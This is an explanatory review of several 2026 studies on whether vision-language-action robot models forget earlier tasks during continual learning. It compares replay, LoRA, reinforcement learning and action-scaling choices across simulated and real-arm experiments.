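All three studies used vision-language-action models, large pretrained robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate large collections of robot demonstrations. Because the instruction is part of the input, one set of weights can serve many tasks, even in the same scene. Most of these models output a short sequence of movements at a time. OpenVLA produces movements as tokens, much as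 a language model produces words. Pi0 starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several passes through part of the network called the action head. Neither model searches through possible futures before acting.

### Low-rank adaptation

Training billions of weights is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction:

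W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d and k. When W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 32, B and A together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The correction BA can change every entry of W, but only by combining 32 independent patterns. After training, developers can add BA to W₀, so the finished model is no larger than before.

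LoRA restricts the weight change to low rank but doesn't limit its size. It also doesn't protect old tasks as separate weights for each task do, because training on the next task changes the same LoRA matrices.

### Replay from a small store

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu, Changyeon Kim and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks grouped into suites of ten. In one suite, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes. In another, the arm puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The most varied suite, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks in different scenes.

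The models learned each suite's tasks in turn by imitating demonstrations. After each task, the researchers stored a random sample of single moments from its demonstrations, each with the correct action. Half of the later training data came from this store. They compared two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with much smaller networks trained from scratch. The table gives the average percentage-point drop in success rate on earlier tasks for the three suites other than LIBERO-10.

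| Model | 10 moments stored per task (0.2%) | 100 stored (2%) | 1,000 stored (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, 3 billion weights | 58.3 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| GR00T, 3 billion | 74.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Diffusion policy, 26 million | 78.0 | 52.0 | 10.2 |
| Small transformer, 15 million | 71.0 | 46.3 | 26.2 |

With 20 per cent of the old data, the pretrained models forgot almost nothing. With 2 per cent, they still forgot far less than the small networks, but they lost 12 to 18 points, which does not fit the researchers' claim that they often achieved "zero forgetting" with that little data.

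Without replay, the pretrained models forgot most of what they had learned. Pi0 lost 69.6 points on the grocery tasks and 56.2 on LIBERO-10, while GR00T lost about 75 on each. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped, with losses of 54 to 77 points. Pi0's language component and action head were trained with LoRA in these runs, so pretraining and LoRA together did not prevent forgetting.

Huihan Liu and colleagues trained Pi0 from three starting points to measure the effect of pretraining. The results below are for a store of 1,000 moments per task, and a negative loss means that performance on old tasks improved.

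| Starting point | Success rate (%) | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on images, text and robot data | 86.3 | −3.2 |
| Pretrained on images and text only | 89.9 | 1.6 |
| Random weights | 65.5 | −3.9 |
| Small transformer, random weights | 67.8 | 19.1 |

With this much replay, the large network forgot no more when it started from random weights than when it was pretrained. Pretraining mainly helped it learn the tasks. Size seems to matter separately from pretraining, since among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11.0 points and the largest gained 5.2. Pretraining reduced forgetting more clearly when the replay store was small.

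A loss in percentage points can also mislead when models start from different levels. On LIBERO-10 with 100 stored moments, GR00T lost 52.5 points and the small transformer lost 38.2. But just after learning each task, GR00T had succeeded 85 per cent of the time and the transformer 40 per cent. GR00T therefore lost about three-fifths of its initial success rate, while the transformer lost nearly all of its own. Huihan Liu and colleagues suggest dividing each loss by the success rate just after learning.

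### Skills that return quickly

A robot that fails at an old task may still have much of what it needs for that task. Huihan Liu and colleagues tested this with Pi0 and a store of only ten moments per task, so that forgetting was severe. They combined parts of the model from before and after it learned the next task. Replacing either the vision-and-language part or the action head with its later version lowered success on the old task, but less than replacing both did. The vision-and-language part accounted for more of the loss than the action head.

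They then took the later vision-and-language part and retrained the model on the old task with all of that task's original data. Pi0 regained its earlier peak in 6 to 11 per cent of the steps it had first needed, depending on the suite. The small transformer needed 33 per cent in one suite and 136 to 187 per cent in the others.

The fast recovery suggests that Pi0 retained much knowledge that its success rate didn't reflect. But before relearning a task, Pi0 had also trained on another task from the same suite, which may have made any similar task easier to learn. Measuring how quickly it learns a similar task it has never practised would help separate memory of the old task from this general benefit. Even if recovery is fast, the robot fails at the lost task until someone retrains it, which requires data for that task.

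### Reinforcement learning without replay

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, also used LIBERO but trained their models by trial and error. Their main model, a version of OpenVLA with seven billion weights, learned five tasks per suite in turn, using GRPO and LoRA at rank 32. It received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It made 10,240 attempts at each task in two of the suites and half as many in the third. The training included no protection against forgetting, such as replay or a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

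On the black-bowl tasks, success rose from 56.9 to 81.2 per cent, and after learning a task, the model lost an average of 0.3 points on it. It lost 1.0 point on the grocery tasks and gained 2.4 on the longer ones. Training on all the tasks together gave slightly higher final success (85.8 per cent on the black-bowl tasks). Success on five black-bowl tasks left out of this training rose from 51.5 to 57.1 per cent.

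Plain sequential training caused little forgetting, so methods designed to prevent it had little benefit and often slowed learning. With elastic weight consolidation, one of these methods, final success on the black-bowl tasks was only 66.1 per cent. Plain sequential training also still worked well when Hu and colleagues changed the task order, the lighting, the camera position and the model, and in a sequence of 30 tasks. Each result is the average of three runs. The experiments took the equivalent of about 3,600 days on a single graphics processor, and Hu and colleagues say they looked for consistent trends rather than statistical certainty.

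They then removed one ingredient at a time on the black-bowl tasks.

| Training | Success before (%) | Success at the end (%) | Loss after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 |

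The model trained on demonstrations learned each task well and then forgot it. Its final score and average loss imply that its success rate just after learning each of the first four tasks averaged at least 91 per cent. This result agrees with the severe forgetting that Huihan Liu and colleagues found without replay. It also fits the evidence from language models that training on a model's own outputs limits how far its policy drifts.

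The small network's loss of 11.4 points looks mild only because its scores were already low. It ended with an average of 13.1 per cent over five tasks, so its average on the first four was at most 16.4 per cent. Adding back the 11.4 points gives an average of at most 27.8 per cent just after learning each of them, far below the 66.8 per cent it started with. Most of the damage happened before or during training on each task, and the forgetting score counts only later losses. By the same calculation, the model without LoRA averaged at most 50 per cent just after training on each of the first four tasks, so it partly collapsed too. These two rows show that the method failed without a large model or without LoRA, but the forgetting scores alone don't show how badly.

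### Fisher energy and update rank

Hu and colleagues suggest that a large network has many directions in which its weights can move without disturbing old skills. To test this, they calculated what they call the Fisher energy of the new task's gradient g:

E(g) = Σ f_i·g_i² / Σ g_i²

Here f_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which estimates how sensitive the old tasks are to that weight. Suppose there are only two weights, with f equal to 1 and 0.01. A gradient that changes only the first weight has an energy of 1, one that changes only the second has 0.01, and one that changes both equally has about 0.5. A low energy means the new task mostly changes weights that matter little to the old tasks.

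The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small network. This supports the explanation, but the figures are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues divided each network's f values by the largest in that network. A single very sensitive weight in the large model would lower its average without making the other weights any safer to change. The measure also leaves out how far training moves the weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the same large model collapsed without LoRA.

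For LoRA, they measured the total change in each weight matrix after training. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in that change, and the nuclear norm is a measure of its size.

| Training | Average effective rank | Variation between layers | Nuclear norm | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
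| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

LoRA at rank 512 caused almost no forgetting, even though it changed the weights in nearly as many independent ways as full training did, so low rank is evidently not what protects old skills. Hu and colleagues point instead to the uneven changes under full training, which altered some layers far more extensively than others. But full training also changed the weights about ten times as much as LoRA did, measured by the nuclear norm. Both methods used the same step size, taken from a standard LoRA configuration. Full training with a smaller step size might have caused much less forgetting. That comparison is missing, so LoRA's benefit could come mostly from making smaller changes.

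LoRA can make supervised training less effective, but the model learned well with it here. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how little information the reward carries. An attempt that ends in success or failure provides about one bit, and the model made roughly 50,000 attempts over five tasks. The LoRA matrices had about 100 million weights, more than enough to store the information from those attempts.

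### Ten tasks on real arms

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) moved the test to a pair of real robot arms. Five tasks used one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five needed both arms and included folding a T-shirt and packing a bag into a cardboard box. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of each single-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task. They used these demonstrations to train all 2.7 billion weights of Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0.

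The robot earned partial credit for each stage it completed in a task. Pushing the box, for example, had four stages, from approaching the box to leaving it in the target area. The table gives average scores out of 100 and backward transfer, which is negative when the robot forgets.

| Training | One arm, final score | One arm, backward transfer | Two arms, final score | Two arms, backward transfer |
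|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| In turn, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In turn, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

Without replay, the robot averaged 99 on the first four single-arm tasks just after learning each one, but 18 on them at the end. With replay it lost nothing, and it did better than when it trained on all the tasks at once for the same total number of steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this advantage to conflicts between tasks during joint training. For the single-arm tasks, though, most of the gap comes from pressing the button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the gap may not be reliable.

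Even when Zhu and colleagues cut the store to its minimum of one complete demonstration per old task, backward transfer was only −8.95. They describe this as a replay ratio of 0.2 per cent, the same percentage at which Pi0 and GR00T forgot heavily in simulation. But the store in simulation held ten isolated moments per task, while a complete demonstration covers every stage of the movement.

How often the robot practised old tasks also mattered. When replay made up 5 per cent of training batches, backward transfer was −21.1, and at 20 per cent it was +1.5. At 50 per cent it rose to +8.7, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

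Finally, Zhu and colleagues alternated between single-arm and two-arm tasks in a sequence of ten. With replay in 20 per cent of batches, the robot forgot much of its two-arm skill. Every single-arm demonstration shows the other arm standing still, so training on these tasks discourages that arm from moving. Raising replay to 30 per cent and favouring two-arm examples by two to one brought average backward transfer to −2.7.

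A model can forget without being taught a new task. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) gave a vision-language-action model extra demonstrations of how to recover in situations where it was uncertain. Training on these demonstrations alone also caused catastrophic forgetting.

### Three criticisms of simulated tests

Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated these models' resistance to forgetting, partly because simulated tasks are too alike. That is plainly true of the black-bowl suite, and the similarity may well have helped the reinforcement-learning method. But models that learned from demonstrations without replay still lost 56 to 79 points in simulation, compared with 69 to 81 on the real arms. The evidence that real tasks cause more forgetting is therefore weak, especially as the studies used different scores.

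They also suspect that pretraining data often include the test tasks, so that a model only has to reactivate familiar skills. Hu and colleagues did first train their models on demonstrations from the same benchmarks, and they chose tasks on which the models already had some success. On the longer tasks, the success rate was already 83 per cent before reinforcement learning started, so the policy needed little change. But overlap can't fully explain why models trained with replay resist forgetting, because the large network that started from random weights forgot no more than the pretrained ones when the replay store was large.

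Zhu and colleagues' remaining objection is that both simulation studies calculated the scale for the robot's movements from all the tasks before training on the first. A robot in use can't do this, because its future tasks are unknown.

### Action scaling

Robot policies usually output numbers between about −1 and 1, and software converts them into physical movements. For each joint, the usual conversion comes from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the data, q₁ and q₉₉:

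scaled action = 2 · (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Suppose a joint moves by between −0.1 and 0.1 radians per step in the first task. A movement of 0.05 radians has a scaled value of 0.5. If the second task has a range of −0.2 to 0.2 and the engineers update the scale to match, an output of 0.5 moves the joint by 0.1 radians, twice as far as before. The robot can fail at the old task even though none of the network's weights have changed. Keeping the first scale avoids this, but a movement of 0.2 radians requires an output of 2, well outside the range the network has learned.

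*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), from the same group, compared five ways of setting the scale, all with replay. It used the same ten tasks, with each set of five taught in two orders. The table gives the average final scores.

| Scale | One arm, original order | One arm, new order | Two arms, original order | Two arms, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
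| First task's, kept throughout | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Each task's own in training, first task's in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Recalculated after each task | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Fixed from separate movements (FAN) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

The second row qualifies the May result. Zhu and colleagues kept the first task's scale throughout and scored 97.2, but this worked only because stacking bowls and cooking bread involve a wide enough range of movement. When pressing a button came first, the single-arm score fell to 45.7. The robot learned the later tasks badly but didn't forget them, so backward transfer was still +0.1. Recalculating the scale after each task did cause forgetting, with an average backward transfer of −22.7 despite replay.

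FAN sets the scale before the first task, using eight recordings of a person steering the arms through general movements such as reaching, grasping and rotating. The range has to be about right, since making it 2.5 times as wide lowered the average score by about 24 points in both new orders. Hong and colleagues chose the recordings without using data from the test tasks. But those tasks came from their group's earlier study, so they may have anticipated the necessary movements more easily than engineers would with unknown tasks.

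### How the results fit together

The studies also calculate forgetting differently. Suppose success on a task falls from 90 per cent to 60, 30 and 0 as the robot learns three more tasks. Huihan Liu and colleagues average the losses measured after each later task, which gives 60 points. Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compare only the first and last success rates, which gives 90 points. Partial credit in the tests on real arms can also make forgetting look milder, because a robot that reaches for the right object but doesn't finish the task still scores points.

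The table shows losses as positive numbers, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Study | Training signal | Replay | Tasks | Measure | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huihan Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations | None | Ten simulated, from one suite | Success, averaged over later stages | 56 to 76 |
| The same | Demonstrations | 20% of old data | The same | The same | −7 to 6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Demonstrations | None | Five simulated, very similar | Success at the end | 79 |
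| The same | Own attempts, with LoRA | None | Five simulated, from one suite | The same | −2 to 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Demonstrations | None | Five real, varied | Partial credit at the end | 69 to 81 |
| The same | Demonstrations | Up to 20% of one task's data, shared | The same | The same | About −2 |

In all three studies, models that learned from demonstrations without replay forgot most of their earlier skill. Both groups that used a well-sized replay store with demonstrations found that it largely prevented the forgetting, in simulation and on real arms. Only Hu and colleagues report near-zero forgetting without replay. They used reinforcement learning and LoRA to train a large model on simulated tasks, and the model started with some skill at each one. Zhu and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so their real-world results don't contradict Hu's result.

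### The missing experiment

To test whether that result holds outside simulation, researchers would need to train a large model on a varied sequence of real tasks, using on-policy reinforcement learning with LoRA and without replay. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have reported such an experiment.

The nearest attempt is *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026). Its robots learned sequences of real assembly tasks by reinforcement learning and kept an average success rate of about 97 per cent on earlier tasks. However, the method is off-policy, and reinforcement learning trains only a small network that refines the movements proposed by a large model. The method also rehearses old tasks by training the small network to reproduce its earlier outputs on stored episodes. Whenever a new task arrives, it retrains the large model on all the demonstrations so far. The tasks all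 involve assembly, so they differ from one another less than folding towels differs from pushing boxes.

Other studies lack different parts of the experiment. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) uses on-policy reinforcement learning and includes real-world tests, but it trains without feedback from the environment. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026), a real arm learns by trial and error, but it practises either one task or several together, not one after another.

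In November 2026, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did teach a real robot tasks in sequence, but by imitation and with 5 per cent replay (*Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning*). Their method pairs images from the current task with instructions from old ones and trains the model to respond as its previous version would. This training doesn't directly conflict with the new demonstrations, because they come with a different instruction.

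One obstacle is time. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the 10,240 attempts per task in the simulated study would take a real arm 85 hours, or nearly 18 days for five tasks. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every attempt then has an advantage of zero. A robot facing a truly unfamiliar task would therefore probably need some demonstrations first, and training on demonstrations without replay caused severe forgetting in all three studies.
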